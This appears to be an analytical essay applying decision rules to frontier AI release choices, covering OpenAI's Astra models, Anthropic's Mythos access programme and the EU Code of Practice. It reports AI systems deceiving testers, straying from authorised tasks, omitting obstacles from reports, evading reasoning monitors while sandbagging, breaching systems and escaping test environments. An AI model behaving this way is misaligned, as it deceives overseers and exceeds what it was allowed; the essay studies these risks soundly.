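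On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, put it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

On November 5, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for research on software flaws (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol followed on November 17. OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

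### What High and Critical require

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches the higher level, Critical, if without human help it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

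At High, OpenAI must protect the model against theft, guard against misuse before releasing it, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. At Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be enough. The 2025 framework did not specify them, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On August 18, OpenAI was still promising a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It set stricter requirements for training during the delay, so it settled at least part of its standard after seeing Astra's early results. That gives up some of the protection that comes from fixing thresholds in advance.

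Under the framework, OpenAI can release a model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group considers the model's ability, the ways it could cause harm, how well the safeguards work, and the risk already posed by other developers' models. The group must be confident that the safeguards are sufficient, but the framework doesn't specify a maximum probability of harm or how confident the group must be.

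Suppose the panel privately treats a remaining risk of 0.001 as the limit, and its uncertainty after safeguards matches the factor-5 interval in the earlier example. The mean, 0.00081, is below the limit, but the upper end, 0.0025, is above it. The framework's wording allows the panel to use either number, so it could judge the same safeguards sufficient or insufficient. The wording also refers only to risk, which leaves open whether a larger benefit could justify accepting more risk.

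### How OpenAI settled the Critical question

The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Human experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also found several unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and, within 12 hours, used one of them to gain privileges that ordinary users don't have.

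Benchmark scores were harder to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but it may have memorized some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

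Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular never saw Astra break into a fully hardened target, and both models failed all seven of the hardest challenges. The Critical definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's expert-led tests covered only one browser and one operating system. The rating therefore depended on judgement and was probably cautious.

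In the notation used for Opus 4, the threshold t lay between ℓ and u in August. Each successful attack raised ℓ, the lower bound on Astra's capability. A failed attack would have done little to lower u, the upper bound, because a better-equipped attacker might still have succeeded. More capability tests could therefore easily confirm OpenAI's fear that Astra had crossed the threshold but could hardly rule it out, and the company had already tightened its controls because of that fear alone. Evidence about whether the safeguards worked was probably more useful for the release decision than further capability tests. The capability tests also allowed OpenAI to report the flaws to the software's maintainers.

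### Ability, behaviour and monitoring

OpenAI considers two ways in which Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could get past its safeguards, or the model could carry out an attack that nobody had asked for. The Critical rating covers only ability, which matters for both. For an attack by the model itself, the risk is roughly

chance of a serious attempt × chance that monitoring misses it × chance that the attack succeeds.

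If these are 1%, 10% and 50%, the risk is 0.0005, half the break-even risk in the main example. If a new version is no better at hacking but four times as likely to attempt an attack, the risk rises to 0.002, twice the break-even risk, even though both versions would score the same on a capability test.

OpenAI slowed down in August because of doubts about ability, but in September the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with Critical ratings, so that rating alone did not prevent a release.

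OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the November models scored close to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, the new models more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had stopped them from doing part of a task.

OpenAI relies partly on AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, Sol, at controlling what that reasoning reveals. In one test, OpenAI told each model to deliberately give wrong answers and hide that it was doing so. The monitor caught nearly all of these answers from Sol but fewer than 11% of those from Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour if Astra attempted it. The company stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade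 monitoring. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evasion in some of the tests described in the November system card.

Weaker monitoring can offset a model's better behaviour. If a model attempts half as many attacks but monitors miss twice the share of them, the same number go undetected. The fall in serious warnings in the replayed coding tasks may therefore not mean that overall risk is lower, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of the combined effect.

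A developer using maximin can overstate the risk by combining the worst cases for these three factors. If each factor could be up to three times its estimate, multiplying the upper ends gives a risk 27 times the estimate. But if the errors are independent and lognormal, and each 90% interval runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, the 90% interval for the product extends only to about 6.7 times its estimate. The 27-fold figure would be reasonable if one hidden cause, such as a model that deceives its testers, could make all three estimates wrong at once.

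### Paying for information

Before deciding whether to release or hold a model, the developer can also test it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing it has a utility of 10 if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous, and holding it has a utility of 0. A perfect test reduces utility by 2 in either case, and the developer releases the model only if it passes.

| Action | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Expected utility | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
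|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −200 | −11 | −200 | 200 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Test first | 8 | −2 | 7 | −2 | 2 |

Under expected utility, the developer tests. It would give up as much as 9 for the test, because testing with no loss of payoff would gain it 10 in the 90% of cases where the model is safe and lose it nothing in the rest. This maximum is called the value of information, and it depends on how unsure the developer is. If testing lowers the payoff by 2, it is the best choice when the chance of danger is between 1% and 80%. Below that range the developer should release without testing, and above it the developer should hold without testing.

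The developer also tests under minimax regret. After a perfect test, the only regret is the test's price, so the developer would pay up to 10, the regret from holding back a safe model.

Under the plug-in rule, the developer treats the likelier state, "safe", as the truth and releases the model. It pays nothing to find out whether the model is safe, because it acts as if it already knows.

Under maximin, the developer also declines to test, but it holds the model, because the worst payoff is −2 from testing and 0 from holding. It would make the same choice if testing reduced its payoff by only one millionth of a unit, even though the test has a 90% chance of showing that it can safely gain 10. Critics regard this as one of the strongest objections to maximin, since the rule is meant for people who lack knowledge but gives them no reason to acquire it.

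Defenders can reply that the refusal makes sense by the rule's own standard. If the model is dangerous, a developer that tests it still holds it afterward and loses 2 without gaining anything. But this defence works only for someone who cares only about the dangerous state, which is what critics object to.

A better reply is that the table should apply maximin to probabilities rather than outcomes. In the version that Gilboa and Schmeidler formalized, the chooser guards against the worst probability in a credible range. Suppose the developer is confident that the chance of danger is between 5% and 30%. The lowest expected payoff is then 5 from testing, 0 from holding and −53 from releasing, so the developer tests, and would do so as long as the upper end of the range was below 80%. This version can still lead people to avoid information, as with the player who would pay not to hear an announcement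 about Ellsberg's urn, but it doesn't rule out paying for tests altogether.

Defenders can also point out that a failed test often shows what to fix. OpenAI searched for ways around Astra's safeguards, found some new ones that got the model to help with attacks, and then added protections against them. Suppose a test lets the developer repair a dangerous model, and the repaired model is worth 5. Testing then has a payoff of 3 in the dangerous state instead of −2. Its worst payoff is now better than that of holding, so the developer tests even under ordinary maximin.

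### When the test can be wrong

No real test is perfect, so let f be the false-negative rate, the chance that a dangerous model passes. If one passes, the developer releases it and loses 200, so testing a dangerous model has an expected payoff of −2 − 200f. If safe models always pass, testing has an expected utility of 7 − 20f and a largest regret of 2 + 200f.

| False-negative rate | Expected utility of testing | Choice under expected utility | Largest regret of testing | Choice under minimax regret |
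|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | Test | 2 | Test |
| 5% | 6 | Test | 12 | Hold |
| 10% | 5 | Test | 22 | Hold |
| 40% | −1 | Hold | 82 | Hold |

The developer stops testing once f exceeds 4% under minimax regret, but continues until f reaches 35% under expected utility. Once f exceeds 45%, even a free test would be useless under expected utility, because the developer would hold the model back whether or not it passed.

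Tests can also wrongly flag safe models as dangerous. Each percentage point added to the false positive rate lowers the developer's expected utility by 0.09, while each point added to the false negative rate lowers it by 0.20. False negatives matter more, even though only one model in ten is dangerous, because the loss from releasing a dangerous one is so large.

Suppose the developer adds a second test, which it runs only if the model passes the first. If each test misses 10% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, only 1% of dangerous models pass both. The largest regret falls from 22 to 4.2, so a developer using minimax regret would test twice instead of holding. Under expected utility, the second test isn't quite worth running, because it lowers the expected payoff from 5 to 4.98.

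If both tests miss the same models, as they might when a model hides its abilities, the second test adds expense without catching any more of them. A developer should therefore spend more on tests that fail for different reasons than on repeating one test. OpenAI partly did this by combining benchmarks, attacks by its own experts, and work by outside laboratories.

### Delay and irreversible steps

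Testing also delays release. Suppose each month of delay reduces the benefit of a safe model by 1. The perfect test is then worth running under expected utility if it takes less than about 7.8 months, and under minimax regret if it takes less than 8. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after announcing its doubt. If each month of delay instead reduced the benefit by 5, a two-month test would not be worth running under either rule.

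In practice, OpenAI's precautions had drawbacks beyond waiting. The company said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also slow or stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to hacking. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

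Instead of testing first, the developer could release the model, watch what happens and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Let v be the share of the harm that occurs before the developer can withdraw the model. Releasing and watching has an expected utility of 9 − 20v, so it beats the perfect test if v is below 10%. Under minimax regret, it beats the test only if v is below 1%.

For serious cyberattacks, v is probably much higher. OpenAI includes a danger in the main part of its framework only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The company can switch off a model, as it did with the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face breach, but it can't recall an attack program that someone has already copied. That breach went unnoticed for a week. OpenAI now monitors Astra's actions in real time and can stop a task automatically, but it warns that this can happen too late to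 prevent harm.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that irreversibility can favour waiting even for someone who is not averse to risk. A developer that holds a model back can still release it after learning more, but if it releases the model and causes permanent harm, nothing it learns later can undo that harm. Waiting has this advantage only if the developer expects to learn something in the meantime.

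Testing can itself cause permanent harm. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test of hacking ability, was not catastrophic, but a more capable model might cause more harm. Let r be the chance that a dangerous model causes the full loss of 200 during an otherwise perfect test. The largest regret of testing is then 2 + 200r, so under minimax regret the developer holds if r is above 4%. An accident during the test affects the calculation in the same way as a false negative after it, so a developer that measures only false negatives will overestimate the value of its test.

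OpenAI could reduce the loss from a mistake by moving in stages. It ran smaller training jobs under stricter controls before restarting the large one, and it let a few testers use Astra's advanced hacking abilities before other users could. This approach helps a developer only if problems are likely to appear at the small scale and the developer is prepared to stop when they do.

### Which rules fit the public record

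The decisions on Astra are easiest to reconcile with expected utility and minimax regret. Under either rule, a developer could delay a model while its danger was unclear, gather evidence, and release it after safeguards had reduced the risk. The developer could also hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results.

The plug-in rule fits OpenAI's behavior less well. OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule out a danger, and its framework treats test results as lower bounds. Both facts suggest that it does not simply act on a point estimate. But OpenAI never published its best estimate. If staff already thought in August that Astra was more likely than not to be Critical, they would have slowed down under the plug-in rule too.

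Maximin over outcomes alone, without their probabilities, doesn't fit OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI released a model that it knew could evade some of its monitors. Maximin over a range of risks might fit, because OpenAI may have believed that even the highest credible risk, after safeguards, was low enough to justify release.

The public record isn't enough to tell which rule OpenAI used, because the company published no payoffs, probability of severe harm or uncertainty set. In the illustration with an imperfect test, a developer that tests and then releases could be using either expected utility or minimax regret if the false-negative rate is below 4%. The two rules disagree only when the rate is between 4% and 35%. If an outsider knew that OpenAI had similar payoffs and had estimated the rate at 10%, they could rule out minimax regret, but OpenAI has published no such rate for Astra.

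OpenAI may not have used a formal rule. Its framework calls for "holistic judgment" in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and executives may have weighed reputation and politics as well as danger. The company announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Beaumont noted that their companies were facing new pressure at the time over how people could abuse their models.

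## Claude Mythos Preview and giving defenders access first

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic had made a similar choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to fix their own software. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy that the leading developers were converging on.

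### From fifty organisations to a public version

*Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic announced on April 7, reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to fix what they could first. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but hoped to release similar models once it had better safeguards.

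The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so AISI could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance alone could explain that rise, but the newer version also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved.

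Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser after an early version of Mythos Preview examined the code. Its earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes, according to a Mozilla post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026).

Repairs elsewhere were slower. According to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. Anthropic had reported about 530 of the serious flaws it found in open-source software to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Many reports were recent, and some fixes go unannounced. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and the company concluded that the bottleneck was now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

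In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. On June 9, it released a new model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, went only to vetted defenders.

Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both versions for everyone to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details, but officials seemed to believe they knew a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that recalling a model on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases. Engadget's *US government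 allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that about 100 US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic kept widening defenders' access. In October, it introduced three access tiers for security professionals. The latest version, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted security teams and life scientists but still not to the public, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

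### A race between patches and exploits

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player game to study how long defenders should have a model to themselves. The AI lab moves first. It can release the new model to everyone, give it to the defender some weeks before the adversary, or withhold it from both. The defender and the adversary then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 one-week rounds.

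The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install the patch. The adversary has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Once a patch is out, the adversary can also work backwards from it to find the flaw. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

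If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps shows who tends to finish first. The table does this for a single flaw, using the success rates that Landolt and colleagues estimate and leaving out the route through the patch:

| Defender uses | Adversary uses | Weeks to ship a patch | Weeks to write an exploit | First to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
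| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 | Adversary, by 1.5 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 | Adversary, by 3.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 | Defender, by 1.5 |

If only defenders get the better model, patches start to arrive before exploits do. If attackers get it too, patches and exploits both arrive sooner, but users still install updates at the old pace, so defenders are no safer.

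The full game gives a similar result. One unit of harm in Landolt and colleagues' model is one week's exploitation of one completely unpatched flaw. When both sides switch from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview, the defender's payoff barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, but attacks become about a quarter more frequent. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the adversary has only Opus 4.6, the defender's payoff rises to −9.47.

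Landolt and colleagues attribute the adversary's advantage to its shorter list of steps, but the advantage also depends on the estimated rates. With GPT-4o on both sides, the same calculation gives about 35 weeks for a patch and 39 for an exploit, so the defender would usually finish first. The adversary has the advantage only with the later models, because estimated skill grew faster at writing exploits than at writing patches.

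The shared level may also matter more over a longer period. Mozilla's Bobby Holley, quoted by Nick R.J., argues that attackers benefit when people can find flaws that machines miss, because an attacker can spend months looking for one. If machines can cheaply find every flaw, defenders can remove them all. A 48-week game with at most three flaws can't model this. Even if Holley is right about the long run, the gap could determine how much harm occurs in the first year.

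The lab's payoff is the defender's payoff minus 0.05 for every week it keeps the model from the public. With two flaws, the best policy for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks of early access. Compared with immediate public release, this raises the defender's payoff by 3.48, and the delay subtracts 1.2, so the lab's net gain is 2.28.

Withholding the model from everyone has almost no chance of being the best option in this game, because the lab could instead give it to the defender alone for all 48 weeks. The delay penalty would be the same and the adversary would be no stronger, but the defender would have the better model. If nothing leaks, early access therefore dominates withholding, except for a small penalty on each action the defender takes.

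### What 95% of draws shows

Nobody has measured these weekly success rates, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them by playing a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each panelist read the same test results and estimated the chance that an AI model would succeed at each step in a week. For writing an exploit, the average estimate was 14% for Opus 4.6 and 26% for Mythos Preview, with standard deviations across the panel of 4 and 8 percentage points.

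To see whether disagreement within the panel mattered, the researchers drew 150 random sets of rates for each of four releases. They solved the game with one flaw separately for every draw and recorded which policy was best:

| Release | Draws in which early access was best | Median weeks of early access | Range from 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 | 8 to 36 |
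| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 | 9 to 25 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 | 2 to 15 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 | 9 to 15 |

In the last row, early access of some length was best in 143 of 150 draws, or 95%. This is good evidence that the recommendation doesn't depend on the panel's exact averages. More draws would make the 95% more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the panel was right.

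The 95% figure also depends on how the researchers group the options. "Early access" covers 48 policies, one for each possible number of weeks, while public release and withholding are one policy each. Early access could therefore be best in 95% of draws even if no single length was best in nearly that many.

The sampling may lower some of the figures. Landolt and colleagues drew the old and new models' rates independently, so the new model is worse than the old one in some draws. For writing exploits, this should happen in about a third of draws for the move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but in only about 9% for Mythos Preview, which may be one reason early access did least well for Opus 4.6. A panel that overrates one model probably overrates the next one too, so the true errors are unlikely to be independent.

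### Why a frequency is not one of the four rules

Landolt and colleagues use the frequency to check how robust their answer is. Choosing whichever policy wins most often would amount to maximising expected utility with a payoff of 1 for the best policy and 0 for any other, so a policy slightly worse than the best would count the same as a disastrous one.

Suppose early access beats public release by 1 in nine draws out of ten and loses to it by 20 in the tenth. Its average payoff is then 1.1 lower than that of public release, and its largest regret is 20, compared with 1 for public release. If public release has the same payoff in every draw, early access also has the lower worst payoff. In that case, a lab using expected utility, maximin or minimax regret would choose public release, even though early access does better in 90% of the draws.

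A policy can also be the best choice without ever winning. Suppose the draws divide equally into two kinds:

| Weeks of early access | Payoff in first kind | Payoff in second kind | Share of draws won | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 0% | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 18 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

Twelve weeks is never best, yet a lab would choose it under all three rules.

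Landolt and colleagues could apply the rules to their own draws by building a larger table, with a row for each of the 50 policies and a column for each of the 150 draws. Each cell would show the policy's payoff with that draw's rates. The lab would then compare the rows by average payoff under expected utility, lowest payoff under maximin, and largest regret under minimax regret. Under the plug-in rule, the lab would solve the game once with the panel's average rates, without the table. This is how the researchers reached 24 weeks in the version with two flaws.

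The published results don't include this table. They do include the average improvement in the defender's payoff for Mythos Preview, 2.17 with one flaw, but the researchers chose the policy separately for each draw. A real lab has to pick one length for the early-access period before it knows the rates. Once both figures account for the downsides of delay, the lab's expected gain can't be higher than the researchers' average and will usually be lower.

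Maximin and minimax regret also depend on the number of draws, because a larger sample tends to include more extreme rates, which can lower the worst payoff and raise the largest regret. The lab would first have to decide which draws were too implausible to count, as Eisenhauer and colleagues did when they discarded distant parameter values in the tuition study.

### Opponents and unknown facts

Landolt and colleagues already use worst-case reasoning in one part of the model, the contest between defender and adversary. They work backwards from the final week. At each point, the defender's value is

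V = max over x of [min over y of xᵀMy].

Here M is a table of the expected result for each pair of moves, and x and y are the probabilities with which the defender and the adversary choose their moves. The defender is using maximin with randomised choices.

The justification is different, though. The contest is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the defender loses, the adversary gains. The adversary is therefore trying to bring about the defender's worst case, so the defender is right to expect it. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that when both players in such a game plan this way, their plans form an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing plans.

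Suppose a company can protect only one of two servers. It loses 10 if server A is attacked while unprotected, and 5 if server B is. If the company protects A with probability 2/3 and B otherwise, it loses 3.3 on average whichever server is attacked. If it always protected B, the attacker would notice and attack A, and the company would lose 10.

Suppose the threat is a hardware fault instead of an attacker, and records show that it strikes B nine times in ten. Protecting B then loses 1 on average, while the randomised plan still loses 3.3. Because the fault doesn't respond to what the company does, planning for the worst now reflects an attitude to risk rather than a prediction, and the company needs some other reason to adopt it.

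The rates in the release model are like the fault, because the true chance that Mythos Preview can write an exploit in a week doesn't rise when a lab decides to release it. Landolt and colleagues are therefore right to use minimax for the adversary's moves and a different rule for the unknown rates. The cleverness of attackers justifies only part of a developer's planning for the worst, since attackers will look for the weakest safeguard but can't make the model more capable than it is. This distinction is harder to apply to a model that deliberately hides its abilities, because the model would then be choosing what the testers see.

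### How far to trust the model

Treating the contest as zero-sum also simplifies attackers' motives. Many attackers want money and stop when an attack isn't worth the effort. Landolt and colleagues say their assumption gives an upper bound on harm. That doesn't make it cautious for choosing a release date, because it can also overstate the benefit of early access, which is the difference in harm between two policies. If real attackers did only a third as much damage with or without early access, 24 weeks of it would prevent 1.16 units of harm, slightly less than the 1.2 units lost through the delay.

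The researchers had to choose a value for the cost of delay because they couldn't find public data on it. They tried a range of values and set it at 0.05, which is within the range where a limited period of early access was best in a test case. For Mythos Preview, early access was best throughout the range they examined, but its length depended on the cost. The 150 draws varied only the success rates and kept this cost fixed.

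The model also assumes full observability, so the defender always knows how far the adversary has got with each flaw. Real defenders seldom know this. Landolt and colleagues argue that the assumption makes the defender too strong but doesn't change the release decision, because the protection comes from the gap in ability. This is plausible, but they didn't solve a version in which the defender knows less, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

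The elicited rates are probably the weakest input. Five roles played by one language model can all make the same mistake, and the spread among their answers doesn't measure it. The rates also describe a defender working on a few flaws, whereas the maintainers in Project Glasswing faced hundreds of reports. In the model, going from one flaw to two doubled the best period of early access from 12 weeks to 24. A large backlog might justify an even longer period, or it might mean that faster discovery does little good until more people can make repairs.

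Giving defenders early access helps them only if attackers don't get the model too. A handful of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had guessed where the model was. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks.

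A leak can be added to the two-flaw version of the model. Suppose that with probability q the adversary gets the new model at once, while the lab still bears the whole cost of a 24-week delay:

| Policy | Payoff if nothing leaks | Payoff if the model leaks at once | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 0 | 0 | 2.28 |
| 24 weeks of early access | 2.28 | −1.2 | 1.2 |

The payoffs are relative to public release, which has the same outcome with or without a leak. The lab chooses early access under minimax regret, and also under expected utility if q is below about 66%. Under maximin, it releases the model to everyone immediately, because a leak would add all the harm of a public release to the losses from the delay.

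The chance of a leak grows with the number of users. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Widening the programme helps more defenders but makes their head start over attackers harder to maintain. However, an immediate leak to every attacker is an extreme case, and a lab that noticed a leak could end the delay early.

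Rivals can also close the gap by releasing equally capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was, like Mythos Preview, already too capable for AISI's tests. Once attackers can use a rival's equally capable model, further delay hurts the lab without protecting anyone. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs, among other extensions, for later work.

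Another is the use of safeguards, which were central to what Anthropic did. Twelve weeks of early access from April 7 would have ended on June 30, and 24 weeks on September 22. Anthropic released Fable 5 after nine weeks, but with its hacking abilities blocked, so in the model's terms the defenders' head start continued. This policy avoids much of the loss from delay while keeping most of the head start, and it could beat all 50 policies in the model if the safeguards hold. Adding it to the list could also change which of the other policies a lab ranks first under minimax regret. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders in a bug bounty found no method that broadly defeated Fable 5's safeguards, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial.

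## The EU Code of Practice and risk thresholds with safety margins

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how much uncertainty to accept before releasing the models discussed so far. In the European Union, a developer also has to justify that choice to a regulator. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, sets out how a developer should turn an uncertain risk assessment into a decision. It requires a safety margin but lets the developer choose its size.

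### From assessment to decision

The chapter covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

A developer that signs the Code first identifies the large-scale risks its model poses and writes scenarios for each. It then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a range or a word such as "moderate".

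Next, the developer needs criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each main risk, it defines tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer must also explain why using these tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to apply its criteria with a safety margin that is "appropriate" and reflects three kinds of uncertainty. The danger may change, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, since testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability or similar assessments may have been inaccurate before. The safeguards may fail if someone gets around them or switches them off.

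Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. Before release, it writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, it must justify its decision, detail the margins and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

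The chapter also endorses the precautionary principle, which broadly says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off guarding against serious harm. But the only conclusion the recital on precaution draws from it is that developers should take current trends in AI development and adoption into account when they identify risks. This may lengthen the list of risks, but it doesn't require anyone to use maximin, and most of the Code's caution comes from the safety margin.

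OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer applies the Code. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than in the company's Preparedness Framework. Its top tier for hacking repeats the Critical threshold that Astra reached. As an example of a safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This margin covers uncertainty about the model's ability. The company says it also applies margins to the risk that remains after safeguards, but it doesn't quantify either kind.

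Other developers often fail to include safety margins when they apply their thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026).

### How far the Code binds developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of AI models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. The Code is voluntary and describes one way to comply. A developer that doesn't sign it still has to meet the Act's requirements.

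The Commission has been able to enforce those requirements since August 2026. The first test came in October, over incidents at AI labs, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

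These cases concern agents that escaped from test environments, so they may not establish how large a safety margin a developer needs before releasing a model. Until the Commission or a court addresses that question, an "appropriate" margin is any margin the developer can persuade the AI Office to accept.

### What a safety margin does

Let R̂ be the estimated risk, m the margin and T the highest acceptable risk. The developer may proceed if

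R̂ + m < T.

If the margin reaches the upper end u of the uncertainty set, the margin test requires u < T. In the simple choice between releasing and holding, a developer using maximin releases if u < c, where c is the break-even risk. The test therefore matches maximin if T equals c, and otherwise does not account for how much good the release would do.

Suppose a regulator sets T at 0.001 for every model, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A developer estimates its model's risk at 0.0005, with a 90% interval from 0.0001 to 0.0025. For small risks like this, it is easier to think of the margin as a multiple of the estimate, here 5. The upper end is above the limit, so the model fails the test however large its benefit:

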